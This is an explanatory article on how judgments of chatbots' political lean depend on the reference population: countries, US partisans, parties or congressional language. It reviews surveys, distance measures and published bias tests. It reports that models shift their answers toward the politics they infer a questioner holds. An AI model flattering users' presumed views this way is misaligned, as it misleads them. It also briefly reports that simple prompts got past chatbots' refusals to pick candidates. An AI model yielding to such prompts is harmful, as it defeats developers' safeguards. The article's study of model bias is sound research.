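# How the "progressive" label for language model opinions depends on which country's population is the yardstick

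## How an opinion comes to be called progressive

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer questions about morals and politics. Since about 2023, researchers have asked them many such questions, often taken from opinion polls. The answers are fairly stable, and they tend to be tolerant of homosexuality and abortion, secular in outlook, and friendly to redistribution. Academics, journalists and politicians commonly call such answers progressive.

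An opinion is called progressive when it lies further than other people's opinions towards social liberalism (a permissive view of matters such as abortion, sexuality and gender), secularism, or redistribution from rich to poor. For a language model, those other people are the reference population, the group whose opinions a researcher compares with the model's answers. The same answer can therefore be progressive relative to one population but not another.

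Many tests name no reference population but still use one implicitly. The Political Compass, a popular website, converts responses to 62 agree-or-disagree propositions into two scores from −10 to +10, one for economic questions and one for social ones. A reader who sees that a model scored −4 on the economic scale and thinks "left-wing" is comparing it with an imaginary person who scores zero. The site's makers set the zero point when they wrote and weighted the propositions, and it doesn't have to match any real person's views.

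The midpoint of a survey question can also become the yardstick without anyone noticing. One widely used question asks whether homosexuality can "always be justified, never be justified, or something in between", on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), as reproduced in Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025). The middle of that scale is 5.5. *Attitudes towards Homosexuality in Europe* (Silvestre Cabrera, Royo Prieto and Aristegui Fradua, 2024) reports an average of 5.12 across 34 European countries, with 18 of them below 5, and treats a score below 5 as a possible sign of intolerance. That reading makes the middle of the scale the yardstick. An answer of 6 is on the liberal side of the midpoint and more liberal than the average in at least those 18 countries. In the United States it is slightly on the conservative side, because the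 American average in 2017 was about 6.5, going by the counts in the International Household Survey Network (IHSN) catalogue entry *World Values Survey* (2024).

The worldwide midpoint is even further away. Equaldex's *Justifiability of homosexuality*, a table on an LGBT rights website, covers 88 countries and territories from 2017 to 2022. When each is weighted equally, 51% of respondents chose 1 to 3 and 23% chose 8 to 10.

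### Parties, voters and countries

Researchers use three kinds of yardstick, and much of the disagreement about the models' politics comes from mixing them up.

Some researchers compare a model's opinions with the positions of political parties and conclude, for example, that it is "closer to the Greens than to the Christian Democrats". They take the party positions from the parties' own replies to a questionnaire, from their manifestos, or from experts who place them on a scale. Which parties exist determines how many reference points there are and where the centre is. In a parliament with eight parties, the middle one may be well to the left or right of the middle voter.

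Others compare the model with the spread of opinion among voters. This takes more data, because they need to know how many people hold each view, not just the average. It also lets them make statements about groups. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on the morality of married people having an affair*, which also covers homosexuality, 59% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats call it morally wrong (both groups include people who only lean towards the party). The figure is 72% among white evangelical Protestants and 3% among atheists.

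Country averages reduce each nation to one point, so a researcher can place a model among dozens of nations on one chart. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used this method for a model from the AI company Anthropic in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, and The Economist's test of 25 models also compared them with many countries. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that an average hides the variety of opinion inside a country. That variety is large in the United States, where the gap between white evangelicals and atheists on homosexuality is 69 points, nearly as wide as the 75 points between Turkey and Sweden on the matching question in Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026).

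### Collecting a model's opinions

The most common method is to give the model a survey question and record its choice. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) did this in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, using 47 questions and ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each prompt contained the question and a request for a whole number on the survey's scale. They asked each model every question twenty times and took the majority answer as the model's opinion. That answer represents some models better than others. Over the twenty runs, Claude Opus 4.6 departed from its majority answer about once per question on average, and DeepSeek V4 did so about five times.

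Models also refuse to answer some questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 gave no usable answer in 21% of runs. To compare all ten models on equal terms, Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions, most of them about controversial topics or specific institutions. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to assign a political label, because controversial questions are usually the ones that separate left from right.

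A voting advice application is an online questionnaire that matches a user's answers on policy with the positions of parties or candidates. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, for example, uses the parties' own responses to 38 statements. A researcher who enters a model's answers gets back a list of parties in order of agreement, so choosing an application also means choosing which parties the model is compared with. The Political Compass looks similar to the user, but it returns a position on its own two axes.

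Other researchers replace multiple-choice questions with writing tasks, such as an essay, a policy proposal or a reply to an open question. These tasks are closer to how people use chatbots. Human readers or a second model then grade the text for slant, but the grades depend on each grader's own standard of what a neutral text looks like.

The human data in the comparison most often come from the World Values Survey (WVS), which Ronald Inglehart of the University of Michigan started in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study. According to IHSN's *World Values Survey*, it has since operated in more than 120 societies, and its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covered 64 countries and societies and more than 80,000 respondents. Tabulations often pool the WVS with the European study because the two share many items.

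Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel condensed WVS answers into a cultural map, which places each country on two axes. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, respect for authority, national pride) to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. The homosexuality item counts towards the survival and self-expression axis, and an item on abortion counts towards the traditional and secular one. Permissive answers to both therefore move a model towards the Nordic countries' corner of the map, regardless of its answers about taxes.

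The European Social Survey (ESS), which began in 2002, covers fewer countries than the World Values Survey (WVS) but in more detail. Its eleventh round surveyed 50,116 people aged 15 and over in 29 European countries and Israel during 2023 and 2024. Wightman and colleagues chose the ESS partly because models' training data very likely includes WVS questions and published results, so a match with WVS respondents might partly reflect memorization.

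### Three measures of distance

With a model's answer and a population's answers in hand, there are several ways to express how far apart they are.

The percentile is the share of the population whose answers lie below the model's. If higher numbers on the scale mean more liberal answers, a model at the 90th percentile is more liberal than nine people in ten.

The standardised distance, written z, uses the population's mean and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers scatter around that mean:

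z = (model answer − population mean) / standard deviation

A z of 0 puts the model at the average, and a z of 2 puts it two standard deviations above.

The agreement score works question by question. In the version that Wightman and colleagues use, the score for one person and one question is

agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

They average this over all questions to get a score for each person, then average those scores to get one for a group. If a person and the model answer every question identically, the score is 1. The formula assumes for convenience that every step on a scale is equally large. The score also never reaches zero. A person and a model at opposite ends of a scale still score 0.1 if it has ten points and 0.25 if it has four, so questions with few options slightly inflate the model's score.

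An agreement score has no direction, so it can't show whether a model is more progressive than the group it is compared with. A model that scores 0.6 could be to the left of the group, to its right, or on different sides on different questions.

Durmus and colleagues compare whole distributions, using a measure related to the agreement score. For each option, they take the probability the model gives it and the share of a country's respondents who chose it, then score the similarity of the two distributions as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of difference. Unlike the other measures, this one registers the difference between a divided public and a model that puts nearly all its probability on one option, even if that option is also the public's favourite. For example, when asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a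 probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it in the survey.

Percentile, z and agreement mostly lead to the same conclusion when a population's answers cluster around one value. Americans' answers on homosexuality don't cluster this way. Of the 2,552 Americans who gave a number on the 1-to-10 item in 2017, 17% chose 1, 17% chose 5 and 35% chose 10. The figures below are calculated from IHSN's unweighted counts, which have a mean of 6.50 and a standard deviation of 3.41.

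| Model's answer | Americans who gave the same answer | Americans below it | z | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0% | −1.61 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 17% | 26% | −0.44 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 4% | 47% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 1.03 | 0.65 |

The answer with the best agreement score is 7, which only one American in 25 gives. The most common answer, 10, gets a lower agreement score than 5 does. A model that answers 10 has a z-score that puts it a full standard deviation to the liberal side of the average American, although more than a third of Americans give the same answer. The model's percentile depends on how ties are counted. It is 65 if only people below the model count, and 100 if those level with it count too.

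The conflict is plainer in an invented population where half the people answer 2 and the other half answer 9, which gives a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 3.5. A model that answers 3 and a model that answers 8 each have half the population below them and an agreement score of 0.65. Yet their z values are −0.71 and +0.71, so the first comes out conservative and the second liberal. The percentile doesn't reflect this real difference between the models, but the z values are based on a mean that is far from everyone's answer.

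Polarisation also shrinks z. An answer three points above the mean has a z of 0.9 in the United States but 1.7 in Nigeria, where the standard deviation on this item was 1.74 in 2012.

### One answer in several populations

Suppose a hypothetical model answers 7 on the homosexuality item. For now, we will assume that such a question measures the same attitude in every country, though this is open to doubt.

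The model's answer is conservative by Swedish standards, since 80% of Swedes score 8 or above, according to Equaldex. It is almost exactly the median among Americans, with 47% below it and 49% above. Only 22% of people in Poland and 2% in Nigeria give a more accepting answer than the model's.

The z values follow the same pattern, though the data are patchier. For the United States, z is 0.15. For Poland, the mean in IHSN (2021) is 3.62 and the standard deviation is 3.08, so z is 1.10. Those figures come from the previous survey wave, and if Polish opinion has softened since then, the current value is lower. For Nigeria, the 2012 figures in IHSN's *World Values Survey 2012, Wave 6* (2021) are a mean of 2.01 and a standard deviation of 1.74, so z is 2.86. Four in five Swedes answered 8 or above, so the Swedish mean is almost certainly above 7 and z is almost certainly negative.

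Those figures do not separate Democrats from Republicans. Pew reports the two parties separately, but its question has a coarser scale. Respondents say whether homosexuality is morally unacceptable ("morally wrong" in the American version), morally acceptable, or not a moral issue. We therefore use a second illustrative answer, that homosexuality is not wrong, and count the people in each group who disagree.

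An economic example comes from *Economic Inequality Seen as Major Challenge Around the World*, for which Wike, Fagan and colleagues (2025) asked people in 36 countries how big a problem the gap between rich and poor is in their own country. We assume the model answers "a very big problem". The American results are split by ideology, so liberals and conservatives take the place of Democrats and Republicans. In both columns of the table, a higher number means the model's answer looks more progressive compared with that group.

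| Reference population | Call homosexuality morally wrong or unacceptable (2025) | Do not call the rich–poor gap a very big problem (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 5% | 73% |
| US Democrats / liberals | 20% | 24% |
| Poland | 28% | 76% |
| All US adults | 39% | 49% |
| US Republicans / conservatives | 59% | 70% |
| Nigeria | 96% | 39% |

(The economic column counts the few people who gave no answer, at most 3% in any of these countries.)

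On the social question, the model's answer is common in Sweden and very rare in Nigeria. On the economic question, most Nigerians agree with the model but nearly three quarters of Swedes do not, so an answer that is ordinary in Nigeria puts the model on the left in Sweden. Poland is fairly close to the model on the social question but further from it than any other country on the economic one. Nigeria's result is consistent with the wider survey, in which the median share who see a very big problem is 62% in middle-income countries and 48% in high-income ones.

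The comparison between countries still fails when it uses the political labels people give themselves. In France, 51% of people who place themselves on the right call the gap a very big problem, compared with 44% of people who place themselves on the left in Sweden.

Whether Poles or Americans disapprove more of homosexuality depends on the survey. In Pew's 2025 data, 28% of Poles disapprove, against 39% of Americans. On the 1-to-10 item, 52% of Poles chose one of the three lowest answers, against only 23% of Americans. The surveys were conducted some years apart, and Pew's offers the answer "not a moral issue", which 37% of Americans chose. Either difference could explain part of the reversal. A model that called homosexuality acceptable would therefore look further from Polish opinion than from American opinion on the 1-to-10 item, but closer to Polish opinion in Pew's data.

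The economic item has a different weakness, because it asks about conditions at home as much as about principles. A Swede may favour heavy redistribution and still think that Sweden's gap is no great problem, because the country already redistributes. A model has no home country, so the researcher must name one in the prompt or leave the model to assume one. Questions about principle would test a model's views on redistribution more fairly, and the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* includes some, such as whether incomes should be more equal or should reward individual effort.

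Pew Research Center has also asked Americans one economic question of principle, whether it is morally wrong to be extremely rich, for example to have billions of dollars. 7% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats say that it is. A model that also called it wrong would be to the left of 70% of Democrats, whereas the model that saw nothing wrong with homosexuality agreed with 80% of them.

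## Measured against American voters and parties: left of centre

Most studies of language models' politics compare the models with Americans, and almost all of these studies place the models closer to Democrats than to Republicans. They usually use "left" to mean the Democratic side of a dispute, whether over taxes or abortion, so they seldom separate economic views from social ones.

### The case for an American yardstick

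Most of the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the maker of Grok, are based in the United States and answer to American customers, courts and politicians.

Americans also consult chatbots about their own elections. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues ran a survey on this use of chatbots. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall (2025) writes that one in five Americans already ask ChatGPT about politics. It matters to a voter like Johnson whether the chatbot sways him towards one of the candidates on his ballot. A model that Swedes would call conservative could still sway him towards the Democrat.

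American partisans are also unusually easy to measure. Pew Research Center asks thousands of people on its standing American Trends Panel roughly 100 questions at a time, and records which party each person belongs to or leans towards. A researcher can therefore compare a model with the full spread of Democratic and Republican answers on well over a thousand questions. Because there are only two large parties, it is also clear what it means for a model to be closer to one than to the other, which would be unclear in a parliament with eight parties.

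On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), under which federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must include these terms, and a vendor that breaks them and fails to fix the problem must pay for the model's removal.

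The order covers federal purchasing, not the chatbots that companies sell to the public, and it allows exceptions for national security systems. This makes it narrower than much of the talk about it suggests. A vendor can meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation).

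The order also contains no test of neutrality and doesn't specify a population against which to judge it. Its examples of ideology are diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, critical race theory and "transgenderism", all disputed between American parties. At the signing, Trump said that Americans do not want "woke" AI "and neither do other countries", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). But Swedes and Nigerians, for example, disagree too much about homosexuality to object to the same answers.

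### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

Both companies published bias evaluations in the months after the order, and both started from American politics.

In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which came out in October, the company describes a set of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. It took the topics from the platforms of the major US parties and from cultural issues such as gender roles. Each topic has five versions, running from an angry liberal question through a neutral one to an angry conservative one. A second model, GPT-5 thinking, then grades the replies for five faults:

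- dismissing the user's view as illegitimate
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to engage without good reason

The grades run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. It also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. That percentage is of all responses, including recipes and code, so there could still be a good deal of bias in conversations about politics.

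OpenAI writes that it began with "U.S. English interactions" and that early results elsewhere are consistent, "suggesting our evaluation framework generalizes globally". The consistency it found was in the main forms that bias takes. One-sided coverage may well look alike in any country, but the topics differ more, and a model could be fair about the Mexican border and one-sided about Catalan independence without getting a worse score.

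Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same thing from opposite sides, such as an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and one in favour of the Republicans'. A grader model checks whether the two replies are equally thorough and willing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

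Anthropic is more cautious about reach than OpenAI. It focused mainly on current US debates and "did not assess performance in international political contexts".

A model can lean strongly to one side and still score high on this test, because it only has to write equally good essays for both parties, whichever it would choose if forced to. The test also takes its two sides from American politics, so it can't detect a slant on questions that both American parties consider settled but other countries still debate.

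Hall argues that neither company should grade its own models, because a model with a slant may not detect the same slant in the text it grades. He also reports that models' grades often differ from those of American readers. Anthropic did try a rival's model, GPT-5, as grader, and it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of individual judgments of even-handedness, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. This answers the worry that Claude grades itself too favourably, but not Hall's objection, because two models with the same slant would also agree.

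### Against the answers of Democrats and Republicans

The standard method for comparing a model with American partisans dates from 2023. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 of Pew's questions and the answers of 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats, Mormons and people over 65. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since superseded. They compared whole distributions of answers, as in the study of countries by Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, but scored them with a different measure:

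alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of answer options. W is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement, in steps along the answer scale, needed to turn one distribution into the other. The score is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for the greatest possible difference, and the researchers average it over all questions.

Suppose a group splits evenly between the two ends of a four-point scale. If a model puts all its probability on option 1, half of that probability has to move three steps to match the group, so W is 1.5 and the alignment is 0.5. The alignment is also 0.5 if the model puts all its probability on option 2, 3 or 4. A model that always puts all its probability on one answer therefore scores badly against a divided group, whichever answer it gives.

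The table gives Santurkar and colleagues' scores for two OpenAI models. The first, davinci, is a base model, trained only to continue text. The second, text-davinci-003, was also trained on human feedback.

| Americans who call themselves | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
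| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

Later papers cite the finding that the base model is nearest to moderates and the tuned model is nearest to liberals. But the tuned model is further than the base model from every group, including liberals, and the gap grew most for the very conservative. Santurkar and colleagues attribute much of this to the tuned model's certainty. It typically put over 99% of its probability on a single option, and its approval of Joe Biden was nearly unanimous, unlike that of actual liberals.

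*The Politics of Language Models*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives text-davinci-003 a score of 0.7 for how closely its opinions match those of the whole public, compared with 0.865 for the least typical of the 60 human groups. The lean also varied by subject, and on religion the same model matched conservatives best. Santurkar and colleagues limit their conclusions to the United States and call for equivalent work in other countries.

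Newer models also lean left. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) applied the same distance measure to 1,540 Pew questions and six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Every model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans, but only on 57–63% of the questions, compared with about 50% for a model with no lean. The two parties hardly differ on many Pew questions, but on the 293 that divide them most, the share was 75–82%.

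Törnberg and Schimmel then added an opening sentence to the prompt in which the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican. On the 500 most partisan questions, the share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share was 85–93%, not far above the default. When the researchers asked the models what an unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time, and most described that questioner as a researcher or pollster.

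So the lean is real under the usual test conditions, but part of it reflects an assumption about the audience. A Republican who states his politics may never see it. The shift was also much larger to the right than to the left, which fits a model that starts close to the Democratic end and has little room to move further left.

Free text gives a similar result. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports that Röttger and colleagues (2025) had models write English texts on debated issues and found that they align closely with Democrats.

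### What American readers perceive

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College, with Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed the anonymised answers, two at a time, to 10,007 Americans, who rated the answers' slant. This produced 180,126 evaluations, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

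On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. Readers judged OpenAI's models the most slanted, about four times as much as Google's, and those from Elon Musk's xAI the second most. When the researchers reran the test on models released by late summer 2025, xAI's Grok ranked as the most left-wing, and Google's Gemini was the only major model that readers didn't see as clearly left-leaning.

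The Democrats' ratings are the best evidence here, because Democrats have no partisan reason to find fault with answers that suit them, whereas a Republican who calls a chatbot left-wing may be reporting how far it is from Republicans. Democrats saw less slant than Republicans did, and in the rerun they saw it in only three of five models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when they considered them unslanted. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, most of all among Republicans.

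Readers sometimes saw slant when an answer left out opposing arguments. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued that the United States should abolish the death penalty because abolition "promotes fairness". It mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and readers placed it on the left. They rated a Gemini answer that gave both sides' arguments as neutral, and an answer from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-wing. All three ratings depend on the death penalty still being disputed in the readers' country. In a country that abolished it generations ago, Alibaba's answer might seem conventional.

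Hall treats this dependence as the point of the method. He argues that contested questions of value have no correct answer to measure against, so the fairest default is the one the American people perceive as fair. He considers this better than leaving the choice to governments or a few chief executives. The argument is persuasive against executives, but it gives no reason to prefer Americans to any other public, and the same survey could be run on Poles or Nigerians. Hall also accepts that what readers see as neutral can be factually wrong.

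### Against the language of Congress

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, used politicians as the yardstick. He collected 1,000 two-word terms that Democrats in Congress use far more than Republicans, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and 1,000 that Republicans favour, such as "illegal immigrants" and "job creators". He then had models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and counted the terms. In outline, the score is

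lean = D(model, Democrats) − D(model, Republicans)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance that Durmus and colleagues used, between two sets of word frequencies. A negative score means that the model writes more like a Democrat. Every chatbot that Rozado tested had one, and the base models had milder ones.

To check the measure, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the results correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' bias. This is good evidence that the measure can rank texts, but it is less clear that its zero is the middle. Rozado also included two models trained to be partisan. LeftwingGPT used many more Democratic terms, while RightwingGPT favoured Republican ones only slightly. He suggests that phrases like "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than "balanced budget". If so, ordinary prose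 would score as mildly Democratic, and some of the chatbots' lean would be an artefact of the measure.

Rozado also used measures other than word counts. Another model classified the chatbots' policy recommendations as mostly left-leaning, their comments on 290 public figures were warmer towards those on the left, and they scored left of centre on three political-orientation tests. Rozado notes that he worked mostly from an American standpoint and that the results might not apply elsewhere.

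### The Washington Post test and its replication

The most widely discussed recent test comes from The Washington Post. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put the questions from the study of perceived slant to six models in June 2026. Each model had a system prompt requiring answers of no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level, with no first person and no title. Schaul sorted the answers by hand into those with left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

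The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of each model's answers that contained only left-leaning arguments: 80% for GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The right-wing network Gab advertises Arya as conservative. GPT-5.5 endorsed single-payer health care, higher taxes on the wealthy and the abolition of the electoral college.

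Claude and Grok gave only the left-wing side in almost the same share of answers, but the rest of their answers differed. Claude gave both sides in the other 57%, while Grok gave both sides in 27% and only the right-wing side in 33%, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). The left-only share therefore doesn't show that Grok took a side more often than Claude and split fairly evenly between left and right when it did.

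OpenAI and Google told the Post that they could not reproduce its one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that few people use Claude under such a word limit. A critic of the test then reran it on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to see how the prompt affected the answers, and published the code and data. With the Post's prompt, the results were similar to the Post's (38% left-only for Claude). The critic then removed the prompt's restrictions in stages.

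| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without any system prompt | 34% | 9.3% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit matters because 30 words leave little room for a second viewpoint. The critic also suspects that the word "essay" prompts a model to argue a case, but the differences behind that suspicion were within the margin of error.

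For the last row of the table, the critic dropped questions instead of instructions, keeping only those on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. Judging by the percentages, about 19 of the 30 questions remained. One dropped question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The Post had scored opposition to conquest as left-leaning, though most Republicans oppose it too.

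This filter is sensible but American, because it defines a real political dispute as one that divides Democrats from Republicans. On the dropped questions, GPT-5.5 had given left-only answers about 65% of the time, based on the same percentages. If American opinion on those questions is also lopsided, such answers show agreement with most of the country more than a political lean.

The critic still found some left lean after scoring the same answers more strictly, counting any preference between the sides even where the model had presented both. On this measure, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least slightly left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. An overall judgment of each answer put 67.4% of GPT-5.5's left of centre, though only 10.5% were solidly left, and rated 81.1% of Claude's even-handed. Removing the Post's restrictions therefore eliminated most of the one-sidedness, but a milder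 left lean remained in GPT-5.5's answers.

The ranking of companies varies much more between tests than the direction of the lean does. Two older Gemini models were the most biased chatbots in Rozado's ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most balanced in the Post's test but came last of five when the evaluation firm Vetto tested whether models stay neutral through conversations of 26 to 30 messages. It passed 30% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.5, 55% for Claude Fable 5, 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 72% for Grok 4.3. Giving both sides in a single reply is evidently a different skill from staying neutral while a user pushes.

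### Forced to choose a candidate

Before the 2026 midterms, the research studio Convovo, led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, told two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races for Congress and governor, and not to hedge. GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok chose the Republican in 92%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*.

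Parikh queried the models through the developer interface. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to choose when he asked them directly, and OpenAI said the study doesn't reflect what its users see. Parikh responds that simple prompts got past the refusals and produced much the same choices.

Parikh also reran 30 races with web search turned off. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, while Grok made no choice in 27 races and picked Democrats in the other three. Grok's Republican choices therefore seem to come largely from what it searches for and reads, including a Christian conservative voter guide and posts on X. Each request to Grok also carried hidden text that Parikh could neither read nor remove, so instructions from the developer may also have influenced its choices.

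Grok is the only clear exception to the left lean, and only in some of these tests. American readers in 2025 thought it was the most left-wing of the major models, but a year later a newer version recommended Republicans almost everywhere.

### An international outlook and a moving centre

The critic who reran the Post's test offers several reasons why models made mostly in America lean left of Americans, including deference to expert consensus and the politics of the developers' staff. Another is that companies sell the same model in Houston, Toronto, London and Nairobi, so a model trained to sound moderate will be moderate by international standards, which can seem liberal in America. As an example, the critic cites GPT-5.5's support for a single-payer health system, which the Post's test counted as left-wing even though conservatives in most other English-speaking countries accept public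 health systems.

The argument works for health care and perhaps for the death penalty, but not for homosexuality, because the average country in Equaldex's table is much less accepting of it than the United States. A model that based its idea of moderation on the whole world would sound conservative to Americans on that subject. The "international" outlook must therefore belong mainly to rich Western countries, or to the people who write most of the English text on the internet. The critic offers the explanation as a considered guess and didn't test it.

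The American centre has also moved. Before Trump, most Republicans supported free trade, and a model that called tariffs harmful would have agreed with them. The same answer now counts as left-leaning. The critic says that most conservatives also supported birthright citizenship and opposed annexing Greenland until recently. Even if a developer had kept its model's answers the same, they would have moved left on an American scale.

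Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a test of seven chatbots on American political quizzes, provides some support for this. Apart from Grok, the chatbots had not changed much as politics in Washington shifted. If their positions stayed the same while the Republican Party moved, their distance from it must have grown.

It is hard to tell how much of the measured lean this explains. OpinionQA found tuned models closest to liberals in early 2023, well before the latest of these shifts, so this can't explain all of the lean. The critic's examples are also mostly policies of Republican leaders, and voters don't always follow their leaders immediately. A yardstick made from speeches in Congress will reflect such a change sooner than one made from surveys of Republican voters. Researchers could measure the drift by scoring one set of model answers, question by question,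 against Pew's partisans from 2017 and again against those from 2026.

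## Measured against European politics: near the centre

Some answers that American tests score as left-wing describe the law in most of Europe. Answers that oppose the death penalty and support state-guaranteed health cover put a model at odds with most Republicans on both issues, but a German Christian Democrat would largely agree with them. People who call the models centrist by European standards usually have such examples in mind. But American tests also cover other issues, and on immigration many Europeans are well to the right of what that claim requires.

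### Four left-wing answers, moved to Europe

In July 2026, 66% of Americans favoured the death penalty for murder, according to Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (2026). Support was 84% among Republicans and 51% among Democrats, 48% of whom were against it. A model that opposes executions is therefore slightly to the left of the middle Democrat.

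No European Union government can bring back the death penalty, because abolition is a condition of membership. The death penalty is now a subject for history lessons, and the Council of Europe's *Young Europeans are not learning enough* (2026) says pupils don't learn why their countries abolished it.

European voters took much longer than their governments to accept abolition, and some still haven't. When West Germany abolished the death penalty in 1949, 55% of the public supported it, and support didn't fall to 23% until 2000, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Gradual Decline in Support for the Death Penalty in Europe* (2025). In France, opponents didn't outnumber supporters until 1999, 18 years after abolition. In Britain, the British Social Attitudes survey first found support below half about a decade ago, at 48%, according to The Week's *Death penalty*. Czech opinion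 has recently moved back towards support. CVVM's *Attitudes Towards the Death Penalty* (2025) found 52% of Czechs in favour, and Expats.cz's *Majority of Czechs support return of death penalty, reversing a recent trend* (2025) reports 45% opposed. So an abolitionist model is ordinary by the standard of European laws, but only a minority of Czech voters share its view, about the same proportion as among American Democrats.

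American tests tend not to distinguish universal health cover from single-payer health care, in which one public insurer covers everyone. The Washington Post's test counted GPT-5.5's support for single payer as left-wing. Nearly all European countries guarantee health cover, and their main conservative parties accept that, but many of these countries don't have a single payer. In Germany and Switzerland, single payer is a left-wing position even though universal cover is a consensus one. Germany has dozens of competing public funds alongside private insurers, and the Christian Democrats oppose the left's plan to merge the two systems. Swiss voters rejected a single public insurer in 2014.

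EU law already requires a permit and a good reason to own most firearms. In a 2019 referendum, 64% of Swiss voters accepted tighter EU gun rules, against the advice of the right-wing People's Party, the country's largest. The Czechs are again an exception, having added a right to armed self-defence to their constitutional charter in 2021.

A bigger difficulty is that "stricter" is relative to a country's current law. An American who wants background checks on every buyer is asking for less than German law already requires. That American and a German who is satisfied with current German law could want the same law and still give opposite answers to the question "Should gun laws be stricter?"

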